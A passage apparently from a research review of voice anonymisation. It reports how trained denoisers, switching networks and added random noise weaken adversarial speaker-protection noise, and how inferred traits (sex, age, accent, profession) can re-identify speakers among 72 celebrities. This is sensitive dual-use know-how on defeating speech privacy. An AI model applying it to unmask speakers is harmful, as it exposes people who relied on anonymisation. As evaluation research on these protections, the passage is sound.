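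Fidelity scores can also conflict. Another trained denoiser, DCCRN, slightly improved the SI-SNR of the MI-FGSM speech, from 31.2 to 31.5 dB, but more than tripled its MSE. A change in volume could explain this, because volume affects MSE but not SI-SNR.

Attackers may not need to remove the noise. Switching to a network the noise was not designed for cuts the EER for MI-FGSM from 55.2% to 18.4%, and then adding random noise cuts it further to 6.6%.

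The random-noise treatment worked less well on Chinese speech protected with SSED. With the second network, it lowered the EER from 29.0% to 16.9% for men and from 38.6% to 26.1% for women. Chen and colleagues had trained the noise generator on English, so this test also changed the language. The denoiser trained on pairs did much better, with EERs of 2.4% for men and 7.0% for women.

The well-informed result describes authorised recovery better than it describes an ordinary attack, because the person who creates the noise also trains the remover and can keep it secret. Near-perfect restoration is then intended, but a leaked remover would expose every recording protected this way. An attacker with only the noise generator is closer to the semi-informed case, where SSED already offers almost no protection.

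### Narrowing down the speaker from traits

An attacker may also be able to identify someone without comparing voices. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) inferred four traits from speech: sex, age (three groups), accent (29 categories, using nationality as a proxy) and profession (six categories). They then looked for people with the same combination of traits.

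The test group had 72 celebrities, of whom 28 had a combination of true traits that nobody else in the group shared. Classifiers given many recordings of each speaker produced unique profiles for 23. But a unique profile can be wrong, so uniqueness alone does not measure how many people an attacker could name.

The true profiles do set a limit on this attack. The published percentages imply 28 people with unique profiles, six pairs, one group of three, one of four, one of five, and one or two larger groups containing 20 people in all. That makes 38 or 39 groups. An attacker who knew every trait and picked at random within the matching group would name one person per group correctly, on average. The error rate would therefore be

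1 − 38/72 = 47%, or 1 − 39/72 = 46%

A random guess from the whole list would be wrong 98.6% of the time. Four traits can therefore reveal a lot in a small group, even if the attacker never reconstructs any audio.

Given one utterance of original speech, the classifiers identified sex correctly 99% of the time, age group 76%, accent 64% and profession 53%. If their mistakes were independent, all four traits would be right for only about 26% of speakers. However, the attacker compares the inferred profile with profiles inferred from known recordings of each candidate, so the profiles still match if a classifier makes the same mistake on both recordings. Rahman and colleagues found a lower error rate with inferred reference profiles than with the true traits, which they attribute to correlated mistakes.

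They also attacked speech from B2, B3, B4 and B5 using classifiers trained only on original speech. In some cases the error rate was as low as for original speech, or lower. This attack does not require access to the anonymiser, so it is easier to carry out than the contest's standard attack.

That result calls for some caution because, on speech from B3, the classifiers predicted no individual trait more accurately than a baseline that guesses according to how common each class is. They were right about sex 47% of the time, age group 31%, accent 38% and profession 26%. With 72 speakers, each additional match also changes the error rate by 1.4 points, so small differences between anonymisers may mean little.

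The size of the candidate group matters just as much. The four traits have 2 × 3 × 29 × 6 = 1,044 possible combinations. Among a million people, each combination would match about 960 on average, although some would be far rarer than others. An attacker who already knows that the speaker works in a particular office might need only one or two traits to identify them.
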